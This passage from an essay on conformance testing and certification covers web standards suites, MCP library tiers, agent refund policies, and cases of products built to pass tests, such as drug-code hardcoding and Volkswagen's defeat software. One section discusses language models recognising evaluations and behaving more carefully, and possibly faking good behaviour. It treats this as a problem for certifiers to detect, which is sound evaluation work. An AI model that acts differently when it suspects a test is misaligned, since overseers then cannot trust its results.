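This plan will find a fault that depends on two components, such as a framework that ignores one engine's "escalate" verdict, provided the tests trigger it. It can easily miss a fault that depends on three. Suppose one server puts the currency at the end of a long tool description, one framework truncates long descriptions, and one model defaults to dollars when no currency is given. The fault appears only when all three are used together. There are 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 such trios and the plan includes 60 of them, so it has a 20 per cent chance of including the faulty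 one. Covering every trio would take at least 300 tests. For a fault that depends on all four components, the chance is 60 in 1,200, or 5 per cent.

The plan also assumes that the agent uses one tool server at a time. The shop's agent uses two, one for card refunds and one for bank transfers, and could split a $350 refund between them. Ten servers form 45 pairs, but the plan includes none of them, and it also omits versions and settings.

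The shop has a much easier task than the supplier because it runs only one combination. It should have the full set of tests, including the malformed requests, run on that combination. The 60 tests are more useful to the supplier, who can't know which combination each customer will choose. A certificate based on them should list the 60 combinations and their results, including failures, and should not describe the other 1,140 as tested.

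## Reporting partial conformance

Few large products pass every test, so their makers need a way to report partial conformance. POSIX certificates had no grade between pass and fail. According to a presentation slide, *POSIX.1-1990,.1b-1993 and Linux*, Linux was "mostly compatible" with the 1990 standard, an early version had earned a federal certificate, and asynchronous input and output still had problems. A programmer could work around the named problem but couldn't tell from "mostly" what else was missing.

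Browser makers faced the same difficulty on a larger scale, because no browser implements every web standard. They have since tried several kinds of score.

### The Acid tests

The Acid tests were web pages that exercised many browser features at once. According to CSS3.info (2008), the first covered the rules for sizing and spacing the boxes that make up a page, and the second covered a broad range of basic HTML and CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. The Web Standards Project, a campaign group, released Acid3 on 3 March 2008. It ran 100 short scripts and displayed a score out of 100.

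The Acid3 score covered only one of the test's three parts. To pass, a browser also had to draw the finished page correctly and run the scripts smoothly. In *Acid3 receptions and misconceptions and do we have a winner?*, lgunther (October 2008) complained that people mistook a score of 100 for a pass. By then, almost every review of Google's new Chrome browser had used Acid3 as an indicator of its support for standards.

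Browser makers worked hard to raise their scores. The teams behind Opera and WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, announced scores of 100 on 26 March, 23 days after the release. Ian Hickson, the test's main author, had not expected that before August. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tracked its progress patch by patch. When Firefox scored 93, Mozilla had patches waiting for four of the seven remaining tests (70, 71, 75 and 76). The other three, tests 77 to 79, needed SVG fonts, which Firefox did not support, so it could not score above 97 without them. Internal builds had reached 97 by October.

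Some of this work was valuable. Acid3 gave points for downloadable fonts and for media queries, which let a page adapt to screen size, and web designers wanted both. But an obscure function earned as many points as a popular one. One developer added two text-handling functions to Firefox only because Acid3 tested them, although web authors had simpler ways to do the same job.

The test also began to hold back the standards it was meant to promote. Hickson and others were simplifying parts of the web platform that few people used. Van Kesteren's *The Acid3 Problem* (2011) pointed out that test 98 checked a property that the new standard was changing, and that other tests expected an error type, RangeException, that standards writers wanted to merge into a more general one. A browser that followed the new standard would have lost points.

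In September 2011 Hickson and Håkon Wium Lie disabled the parts of Acid3 that might conflict with future standards, including those on SVG fonts and animation. *Acid3 2011 Update* (van Kesteren, 2011) reproduces a statement in which Hickson acknowledged that some browsers' scores rose as a result, in some cases to a full pass. In *Future plans for SVG Fonts and SVG (SMIL) Animation in browsers*, posted to a W3C mailing list, Dailey objected that dropping the hard parts of SVG because vendors disliked them would weaken the W3C's credibility.

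Hickson and Lie were right to change the test, since a test should follow its specification. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, later removed support for SVG fonts. But changing the test meant that nobody could compare a score from August 2011 with one from October without knowing which version of Acid3 had produced each.

### From vendors' tests to a shared suite

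Microsoft's Internet Explorer failed more of Acid3 than any other major browser. Microsoft had meanwhile contributed 2,524 tests to the official CSS 2.1 suite, and lgunther gave it credit for this. Such contributions are useful because writing tests is slow and unglamorous, but they are biased towards the contributor. A company finds it easiest to write tests for features it has already built, so its own browser will tend to do well on them.

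Browser makers now pool their tests in web-platform-tests, which Chromium's *web platform tests* describes as the main suite that all browser engines share. Chromium's developers import tests from it and send their own changes back. The suite contains about two million subtests, which are the individual checks within a test.

The web-platform-tests maintainers built the suite to help engineers find bugs and did not try to balance it across the web platform. Tests of text encoding, for example, make up a surprisingly large share because they are easy to generate. A browser's overall pass rate therefore depends heavily on which features have the most tests.

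The pass rate also depends on the counting method. *WPT Pass Rates*, on the website of Servo, another browser engine, describes two methods. One counts every subtest equally, and the other gives each test a score between 0 and 1 for the share of its subtests that pass. In one example with 109 tests and 258 subtests, the first method gave 87 per cent and the second gave 96 per cent for the same results. Counting only the tests that passed completely gave 94 per cent.

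These differences matter when a company uses the pass rate as an entry requirement. Browsers on the iPhone normally have to use Apple's engine. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* allows other engines there if they pass 90 per cent of web-platform-tests and 80 per cent of Test262, the suite for JavaScript.

Ladybird, a new browser engine, first passed 90 per cent of web-platform-tests in October 2025. Ladybird (2025) reported 111,431 newly passing subtests that month and attributed most of the increase to an update that had added 100,751 subtests to the suite. The new tests mainly covered WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. If they had covered a feature that Ladybird lacked, its pass rate would have fallen to about 86 per cent with the same software.

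### Interop and its scores

Browser makers dealt with the imbalance by agreeing on a smaller set of tests each year. Their project began as Compat 2021 and became Interop in 2022 (Willison, *Launching Interop 2026*). Its current members are Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a company that develops browser software.

Anyone can propose a feature for Interop. It needs a stable specification and a good set of tests, and web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* adds that no browser vendor should have an outstanding objection. The draft rules in Interop's *2025 proposal selection process* required support from two organisations and no objection from any other, so any member could veto a proposal. According to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026*, the group received more than 150 proposals for 2026 and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas.

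Each browser gets a score for the tests in these areas. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* defines a joint Interop score as the percentage of tests that pass in all the major engines. On 3 September 2026 the preview versions of Chrome and Edge scored 98, Firefox 96 and Safari 92, an average of 96. The joint score was lower because a test counts against it if even one browser fails. Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see* (2026) put it at 89 in late August. The joint score is more useful to a developer whose page has to work in every browser.

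The case for publishing these scores is strong. The joint score rose from 46 to 95 in 2024. In 2025 the joint score for preview versions rose from 29 to 97, and Safari's from 43 to 99, according to WebKit's *Interop 2025*. The 2026 score had already risen from 39 to 89 by late August. Some of these gains would have come anyway, since members can choose features they already planned to build. Still, the agreement gets competitors to work on the same features in the same year, and developers can start using a feature sooner when no browser lags far behind.

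The score is a weak description of a browser, though. WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* explains that the focus area for IndexedDB, a database inside the browser, covers only one new method. WebKit also states that four of the 20 areas make up 20 per cent of the score, so each area counts for about 5 per cent. According to Bytes' *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard* (2026), Firefox passed only 4.7 per cent of the tests for container style queries in February 2026. These queries change an element's appearance based on settings on the element that contains it. A browser with that result could still score about 95 overall if it passed everything else.

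Mozilla's *Interop 2022* (2022) explains that 10 per cent of each browser's score that year came from members' joint progress in investigating features they could not yet test properly. This part was the same for every browser, so it did not describe any individual browser.

The tests could also be wrong. In 2025 Mozilla found that a browser could score well on two focus areas while behaving differently from its competitors. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification, which usually happens when someone writes a test to match one browser's behaviour. A browser that follows the specification then fails that test. Mozilla delayed the features in Firefox while it reported the faults, and both the specifications and the tests improved.

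The selection also leaves out features that people want. People had asked for the image format JPEG XL for years, but in 2026 it was still only an investigation area because it had too few tests. Microsoft (2026) called for "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers" in the selection and publishes its own dashboard of features it thinks developers need most. By May 2026, according to Open Web Advocacy's *28 percent faster*, Chrome and Microsoft's Edge each passed about 24,000 of the 25,500 tests on that list, and Safari passed just over 5,000. Open Web Advocacy campaigns against Apple's browser rules, and Microsoft picked the features. Even so, Safari scored about 20 per cent on Microsoft's selection and 92 per cent on one that Apple had helped to negotiate.

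### Tiers for Model Context Protocol libraries

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol sort its software libraries into three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within 6 months | No commitment |
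| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

The percentages apply only to "applicable required tests", which exclude tests for other versions of the protocol, tests for experimental features, and any that the suite's maintainers have marked as pending, skipped or disputed. Tests of compatibility with older versions count only if the library claims it. Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since a library shouldn't lose its tier over a feature that may never become final. But "100 per cent" then means 100 per cent of the remaining tests, and the tier doesn't show how many remain. If a tier 1 library fails any test continuously for four weeks, the maintainers may move it down.

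A more serious problem with tier 2 is that its 80 per cent threshold does not specify which requirements a library may leave unmet, as a conformance level normally would. Two tier 2 libraries can therefore each fail a fifth of the tests and share no failures. In the original proposal, *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) recognised a similar problem with listing only the protocol version that a library supports. The library might support everything in that version "except OAuth", the standard that lets a program access an account without knowing its password. A percentage hides the same exception if the OAuth tests make up no more than a fifth of the total.

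### The PHP library's audit

The MCP library for the programming language PHP went through an official audit on 19 August 2026. MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that the server side, which offers tools to agents, passed all 67 tests, while the client side, which connects agents to servers, passed 10 of 50. Nearly all the failures were in authorisation, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server.

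| Part of the library | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server side | 67 of 67 | 100% |
| Client side, authorisation | 1 of 39 | 3% |
| Client side, everything else | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| All tests pooled | 77 of 117 | 66% |

The pooled rate of 66 per cent does not reflect how well any one part of the library works. A developer building a server can expect the library to work, but a developer whose client has to log in to a protected server should wait or use something else. The pooled rate would also be easy to raise without fixing any of the authorisation failures. If the suite gained 83 server tests and the library passed them all, the total would be 160 of 200, or 80 per cent.

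The audit avoided this mistake by comparing the client's 20 per cent with the threshold separately. The library stayed in tier 3 because of that score and because it had never had a stable release. Harper and Weinberger had earlier planned to begin by testing only servers, because far more developers build servers than clients. Those tests would have given the PHP library 100 per cent and would not have revealed the problem with its client.

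Even the separate rates don't show how dangerous the failures are. A client that fails an authorisation test may simply be unable to log in, or it may accept a reply that it should reject, which is a security hole. The maintainers' list of missing work includes automatic registration of new clients, where a failure seems more likely to prevent login, and validation of the issuer (the server that grants access), where a failure could create a security hole. A certifier therefore needs to record what the product does when it fails, as well as how often it fails.

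### Reporting on a safety policy

A certifier of agents shouldn't average results across requirements. Suppose two gateways each score 90 per cent by passing nine of ten refund tests. One fails the remaining test because it refuses all store credit, and the other because it accepts forged approvals, which lets a thief take money.

Giving important requirements more weight helps only a little. Suppose the weights add up to 100 per cent and a product needs 80 per cent to be approved. Failing one requirement then blocks approval only if that requirement weighs more than 20 per cent, and at most four requirements can weigh that much. With a threshold of 95 per cent, at most 19 requirements can each block approval. An agent with many serious rules would soon exceed that limit, and every minor rule included takes weight away from the serious ones.

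It is simpler to write a short list of requirements that must all pass. The policy's owner should choose them before testing starts, based on how much harm each failure could do. For the refund policy, the shop might choose seven of the ten assertions: 1 and 2 on the $200 limit, 3 on forged approvals, 5 on engine errors, 6 on unapproved refunds by any route, 7 on approvals that the agent issues itself, and 8 on split refunds.

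The shop might accept a failure on an expired approval, because a person did once agree to the refund, or on store credit, because no cash leaves the business. It might also tolerate small errors in currency conversion. Its agent probably has dozens of other rules, such as those on greetings or delivery estimates, that can also stay off the list.

In the third laboratory's examination, the shop passed eight of ten assertions but failed 6 and 8, which are both on this list. It should not get a certificate for the refund policy, even though another shop that also passed eight might deserve one. It could still get the narrower certificate that covers only the gateway and its two payment tools, with the exclusions stated.

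Each side of an interface also needs its own result. Suppose a policy engine returns the right verdict for ten forbidden refunds, but the framework enforces only eight verdicts and pays the other two refunds. Pooling the results gives 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The separate results, 10 of 10 and 8 of 10, show that the framework needs repair. A joint result like Interop's, which counts a refund only if both products handled it correctly, gives 8 of 10, the figure that matters to a shop using both.

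The maker should also publish its known failures. The PHP library's maintainers had declared all 38 authorisation failures in public files before the audit, so a developer could find the gap without waiting for an auditor. A list like this also makes a new failure easier to spot. An entry for the shop's gateway could read:

| Item | Known failure 1 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Refunds on one order that total more than $200 need approval (assertion 8). |
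| What happens | The gateway checks each refund separately and allows two payments of $175. |
| Affected | Gateway 4.2.1 with refund policy, revision 17 |
| Until the repair | A person reviews any second refund on the same order. |
| Effect on the certificate | The certificate makes no claim about several refunds on one order. |

### Whether strict rules discourage disclosure

If one failure can cost a maker its certificate, the maker has a reason to keep quiet about any failure the laboratory might miss. Suppose losing the certificate until a repair is ready costs $100,000, whether the maker discloses the failure or is caught, and the laboratory has a one in four chance of finding the failure by itself. Concealment then costs $25,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for disclosure. Disclosure is less expensive only if being caught costs more than $400,000.

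Gray and colleagues described an alternative kind of programme, which certifies any product that has completed the tests and lists its errors. This removes most of the reason to hide a failure, but it relies on buyers to read the list, and the Coast Guard dispute showed how little they may check. A certificate for a gateway that accepts forged approvals would mislead a busy shop owner even if the failure were printed below the heading.

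The PHP library is some evidence that developers can be open about failures even when a threshold is strict. Its maintainers published failures that kept the library out of tier 2. But they lost little by doing so, because anyone could find the same failures by running the public suite, and tier 3 has no minimum score. A company selling a payment gateway would have much more to lose by publishing its failures.

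A certifier can keep the must-pass list and still make disclosure cheaper. A maker that declares a failure outside the list shouldn't lose its certificate for it. For a failure on the list, the certifier can offer a quick retest and a narrower certificate in the meantime. If that reduces the cost of disclosure from $100,000 to $20,000, the maker in the example does better by reporting the failure than by hiding it. The certifier can also raise the chance of detection by using tests the maker did not write, and can suspend a certificate for longer when the maker knew about a failure and did not declare it.

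## Catching products built to pass the test

A maker that wants to hide a failure can build a product that passes the certifier's tests but behaves differently for customers. Companies have done this with medical software and cars. Test results can also mislead without fraud. A maker may tune a product to public tests, and a language model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test, although nobody programmed it to. A certifier who confuses these causes may accuse an honest maker or choose a remedy that doesn't work.

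### Sixteen drug codes

In the 2010s the US government paid doctors up to $43,720 each through Medicare to use certified software for patients' records. To get a certificate, a software company had to declare that its product met the criteria and then pass tests at an accredited laboratory. The laboratory followed published scripts, so companies knew every step in advance.

One criterion required the software to send RxNorm codes with electronic prescriptions. RxNorm is a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017, the large vendor eClinicalWorks learned from the scripts which 16 drugs the laboratory would ask for. It then typed the codes for those 16 drugs into its software instead of programming the software to look up any code in the full database.

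The product got its certificate on 24 July 2013. In May 2015 the certifier retested it with the same script and the same 16 drugs. The product passed, although it still did not send RxNorm codes for customers. Testing one drug outside the list would probably have exposed the problem.

The company settled for $155 million. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* reports that the company and three founders were liable for nearly all of it, while the developer in charge of the drug codes paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The settlement required five years of outside oversight of the company's software quality. No court ruled on the allegations.

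eClinicalWorks (2017) told customers that it had admitted no wrongdoing and that the missing codes were "completely inadvertent". It pointed out that most major pharmacies did not support RxNorm and had filled more than 500 million of its users' prescriptions without the codes. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't explain why anyone would type in exactly the codes in the script, and the letter did not address that allegation.

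The company had a better defence for its batch export of patient records. Its first certifier accepted the feature in 2013, but a second rejected it in 2015, the year the government clarified the requirement. A certifier should treat such a disagreement as a dispute about the wording of the requirement.

A second case involved a product that customers never received. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023), filed as part of another settlement, alleged that a competitor, NextGen, had added missing functions to a temporary version of a companion program and used that version only for the certification test. NextGen left the program out of its answers to a questionnaire that asked for any additional software used in testing. Its employees called the approach "smoke & mirrors". NextGen did not keep the temporary version, so nobody can now establish exactly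 what it did.

### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators tested a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but in about 2006 its supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that both met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers.

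Its engineers instead wrote software that recognised the published pattern. The software kept the car's emissions within the limit during a test but made the emission controls much less effective on the road. When it pleaded guilty, Volkswagen agreed to these facts in a statement published by the US Department of Justice.

The software sometimes failed to detect that a car was on the road. When exhaust parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long, which put stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software to start in road mode and to also use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen later installed the change in customers' cars and told the owners it was an improvement.

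Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on set routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both stayed below the limit on the standard laboratory cycle. The study did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both of these cars as Volkswagens.

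The third car met the limit on most routes and exceeded it about tenfold on hilly ones. High road emissions alone therefore do not prove cheating, since steep hills strain a car more than the laboratory cycle does. The researchers confined their conclusions to the three cars.

Regulators needed another 17 months to get the real explanation. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and blamed driving patterns and technical issues when it answered regulators. They repeated the tests, asked more specific questions and threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement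 by CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put the emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

Both agencies then told carmakers to expect additional tests. CARB tested larger Volkswagen and Audi diesels with a new screening method alongside the standard cycles. *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* (CARB, 2015) announced evidence of cheating in those engines too. Volkswagen denied the allegation the same day, 2 November 2015. On 19 November Audi admitted that the engines contained three undisclosed functions, one of which legally counted as a device for defeating the test.

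### Tuning to a public test

In 2003 reviewers used 3DMark03, a program that draws game-like scenes and scores a card's speed, to compare graphics cards. Its maker, Futuremark, audited the drivers (the software that programs use to control the card) and accused NVIDIA of cheating. According to *Futuremark reports on Nvidia driver cheats*, a forum post that reproduces some of the findings, NVIDIA's driver detected the benchmark's loading screen and then skipped an instruction to clear part of the card's memory. When Futuremark drew the loading screen differently, the driver no longer seemed to detect the benchmark and carried out the instruction.

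NVIDIA's rival ATI admitted tuning its drivers for the benchmark, as The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03* reported, and promised to remove the changes. NVIDIA did not accept the charge. It said in a statement reproduced by Hartware that it regularly worked with game developers to optimise their games for its cards and would have preferred to do the same for 3DMark03.

Ten days after publishing its audit, Futuremark withdrew its accusation that NVIDIA had cheated. A joint statement by the two companies, printed in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003), called the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". But NVIDIA's scores fell by 14 to 22 per cent when ZDNet tested with a version of the benchmark that blocked the optimization, according to Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims*.

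NVIDIA's argument works for games, because players benefit when a driver suits the game they play. But people run a benchmark to predict how fast a card will be in other programs, and a shortcut triggered by the benchmark's loading screen makes that prediction less accurate. Futuremark's first judgement about the loading screen therefore seems the better one, whatever NVIDIA intended.

It is hard to write a rule that forbids such shortcuts but allows ordinary improvements. Futuremark (2003) published guidelines for acceptable tuning in September, four months after its audit. A later version prohibited replacing any of the requested work, even if the result stayed the same. A programmer objected in asawicki.info's *What do we have from benchmarks?* (2014) that this would stop a driver from replacing 2+2 with 4. It is more practical for the tester to change details that should not matter, such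 as the loading screen or the program's name, and check whether the improvement remains.

A maker can also tune a product to the test without writing any special code. Suppose the public refund suite shows that a gateway reads "1,000.00" as 1. The developer fixes that format but does not think of "1.000,00", which is how many Europeans write the same amount. The product now passes the public test but still pays out a thousand euros without approval. Firefox's developers added functions only because Acid3 tested them. This kind of tuning makes the score a worse guide to everything the suite leaves out, even though nobody has deceived anyone.

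Choosing which results to publish can raise a score even if the product stays the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined an undisclosed policy at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. The policy let model makers test several variants privately and choose which scores to retract. The paper also examined whether unequal access to the leaderboard's data encouraged some makers to fit their models too closely to the leaderboard.

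A maker that tests in private can make many attempts and publish only the best result. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of an agent, each with a one in ten chance of passing a certification test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. A certifier should therefore require makers to register each attempt before it starts, and should print the number of attempts on the certificate.

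### When the model recognises the test

A language model may infer that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning, right or wrong, about how people will grade or oversee it. The term also covers a model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch it if it didn't.

In September 2026 OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model. The amendment cautions that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others, and that readers should weigh that result against the findings on the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

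In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that GPT-6 Astra could be faking good behaviour and still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. This does not show that the model was faking. But a certifier needs positive evidence of good behaviour, so the argument is a stronger reason to withhold a certificate than to accuse the model of faking.

Recognition undermines the behaviour promise much more than the enforcement promise. A deterministic gateway applies the same rule whether or not the model recognises a test, and direct tests of each login and channel don't rely on the model. Recognition casts doubt only on results that depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether it would split a $350 refund in two if a customer asked.

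For those results, a certifier should report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test and whether it behaved better in those runs. The absence of such signs would not prove that the model failed to recognise the test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Countermeasures and their costs

**Random or secret tests** would have been the easiest remedy for the drug codes. The certifier could have published the whole RxNorm vocabulary, said that any drug in it might be tested, and picked the test drugs at random on the day. Even if a company had typed in half of the codes, ten randomly chosen drugs would all come from that half only about once in 1,000 attempts. The same method works for an exact refund rule, because software can choose an amount, currency and order number and calculate the correct answer.

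The results are harder to compare because each product gets slightly different tests. Where the answer needs human judgement, somebody also has to write and check every new case. The tests are also hard to keep secret. If the maker hosts the model or the gateway, its servers receive each test request, so the laboratory should treat a secret test as public once it has used it.

**Changing surface details** takes even less work. A tester can alter customer names, wording and the order of requests, much as Futuremark changed its loading screen. These changes may accidentally make the test harder, so someone has to check that the correct answer and the difficulty have stayed the same. A determined maker can also find another clue that a test is running, as Volkswagen did with the steering wheel.

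**Taking samples from production** addresses cases like NextGen's. A former government official who had worked on the certification programme wrote on The Health Care Blog that software companies should ask their own staff whether the tested software was exactly what customers could get. In many cases, the official wrote, it was not. A laboratory can buy the product through an ordinary account, compare it with the certified version and keep a copy of what it tested.

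The laboratory often can't copy a hosted agent, because the software runs on the maker's machines. It then has to test through a customer account that the maker can't trace to the laboratory, which costs money and may need the maker's consent in the contract. Testing production samples alone would not have exposed Volkswagen, because customers' cars contained the same cheating software and would have passed the standard test.

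**Tests in normal use** exposed Volkswagen. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the road study received only about $69,000, although the researchers had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options. US health-software rules now include a version of this kind of testing. *Electronic prescribing* (2025), from ONC, the government office that runs the certification programme, lists "real world testing" among the conditions attached to the prescribing criterion.

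The equivalent for the shop is to check that every payment above $200 in the past month had an approval. This needs no invented customer, which the model might recognise as a test. But the auditor needs access to customers' records, learns of a violation only after the money has gone, and may see few difficult requests in an ordinary month. If the model has been told about the monitoring or can detect it, the audit shows only how it behaves while monitored, so the shop should keep the monitoring in place.

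**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that no outside test can detect. Brendan Delaney noticed faults in eClinicalWorks's software while installing it for New York City's Rikers Island jail. He later sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. His lawyers quote him as saying that city officials were indifferent to his warnings (Phillips & Cohen, 2017). Two nurses who used NextGen's software in South Carolina's prisons brought the case against that company.

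This route is slow and depends on someone willing to take the risk. Delaney sued nearly two years after the product got its certificate, and the settlement took another two years. Volkswagen engineers objected internally in 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. A certifier therefore needs its own confidential reporting channel, open to customers as well as the maker's staff, and has to pay someone to sort serious reports from mistaken ones.

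eClinicalWorks and Volkswagen faced large penalties. HIStalk's *News 6/2/17* (2017) estimated the eClinicalWorks settlement at 35 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Volkswagen's penalties came to $4.3 billion for about 590,000 vehicles, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In both cases the government could demand evidence and bring charges, powers that a private certifier of agents does not have.

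A private certifier can at least withdraw the certificate and publish the reason. eClinicalWorks told customers after the settlement that its software remained fully certified, which must have made the settlement less of a warning to its competitors. The certifier should also make each maker sign a statement that lists all software used in the test and declares that none of it recognises the test. It is easier to prove that such a statement is false than to prove that the maker intended to cheat.

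### Comparing public and fresh tests

Suppose a maker publishes 200 refund tests and its product passes all of them. A laboratory then writes 200 variants with different amounts, names and wording, and the product passes 176.

| Suite | Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Fresh variants | 176 of 200 | 88% | 82.8% to 91.8% |

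The intervals use Wilson's method, which still works when a product passes every test. The observed difference is 12 percentage points. Newcombe's method combines the distances from each pass rate to the ends of its interval:

- lower end = 12 − √(1.9² + 3.8²) = 7.8 points;
- upper end = 12 + √(0² + 5.2²) = 17.2 points.

The public score therefore probably overstates the product's performance on tests like the fresh ones by about 8 to 17 points. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because if 24 failures fell at random among the 400 tests, all of them would land in the fresh suite only about once in 35 million tries.

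The calculation treats the 200 variants as independent. If the laboratory made ten variants from each of 20 templates, three faulty templates could account for all 24 failures, and the uncertainty would be much greater. The laboratory should also count the failures by template.

A lower score on the fresh tests does not by itself prove that the maker cheated. The developers may have fixed only the bugs that the public suite revealed, the model may have seen the public tests during training, or the fresh tests may be harder or contain mistakes. To check whether the fresh tests are harder, the laboratory can run both suites on a version of the product released before the public suite existed. If that version passes 180 public tests and 178 fresh ones, the fresh tests are probably not much harder. If it passes 180 public tests but only 158 fresh ones, difficulty could explain most of the gap.

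A smaller experiment gives better evidence of special code. The tester repeats a public test that the product passed, changing only the order number. If the gateway refuses an unapproved $350 refund on the order in the public suite but repeatedly pays the same refund on other orders, the maker should explain the difference. Reading the source code could then show whether the product contains special code, as it could have for the 16 drug codes.

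The certifier can refuse the certificate without knowing the motive. If even one of the 24 failures is a real unapproved payment above $200, the product does not conform. After the refusal, an honest maker should be allowed to repair the product and have it retested on new variants, while a maker that wrote code to recognise the tests should lose its certificates for other products until the laboratory has checked those products too.

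A perfect score on both the public and the fresh tests would not rule out cheating. Software that detects the laboratory's account or equipment would pass both, so the certifier would still need evidence from normal use.

### The maker's right to inspect a secret test

Keeping tests secret makes cheating harder, but faulty tests are also harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faulty labels in τ-bench because they could read its tasks. If a laboratory had kept those tasks secret, an agent's maker might have lost a certificate over a faulty label without being able to show that the label was wrong.

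The graphics dispute shows the danger of accusing a maker before hearing its explanation. Futuremark and NVIDIA said in their joint statement that they had their first detailed discussions in six months only after the audit came out. They might still have disagreed if they had talked earlier, but Futuremark could have settled its definition of cheating before accusing NVIDIA.

A certifier can publish the requirements, the method for generating tests and several examples, and keep only the actual tests secret until the examination. A reviewer with no stake in the product should check the secret tests first. Before the examination, the laboratory can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. When the laboratory reveals the tests, the maker can use the hash to confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

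After the examination, the maker should receive every failed test in full, with the expected answer, the logs and the policy passage the test is based on. The maker can then contest a test through the same procedure as any other dispute, before the certifier announces the result. In the example, this would mean revealing at least 24 tests and writing 24 replacements.

Replacing tests that the maker has seen is expensive for a small laboratory, especially if people have to write them by hand. For exact rules like the refund limit, software can generate replacements with little effort, so the certifier has little reason to withhold the originals. For tests of a model's judgement, each replacement may take hours. The certifier should still disclose these tests and include the cost of replacing them in its fee, because a maker that can't examine the evidence against it has good reason to distrust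 the result, and so do its customers.

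## Measuring an agent that varies from run to run

An agent can fail a test that it passed an hour earlier, even if nobody has changed it or tried to cheat. The older suites had no good way to report such variation, because each test ended in a single result.

### One result per test

A POSIX test could end in a plain PASS or FAIL because a program that tries to open a missing file should get the same error code every time. A vendor could run the suite in-house and expect the accredited laboratory to get the same results later.

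A language model usually chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable, because small rounding differences on a busy server can still change a word and everything after it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each agent five times on every task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier review had found free of wrong labels.

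The consistency score for each task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Average consistency was low for all 15 models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. A high score doesn't show that an agent complies, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

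A single run can easily miss a violation. If the agent mishandles a certain refund request in one run out of five, a laboratory that tries the request once has an 80 per cent chance of recording a pass.

Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to check the airline runs for violations. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common type. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure.

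### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent breaks the policy in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that *n* runs contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. An agent with a rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20.

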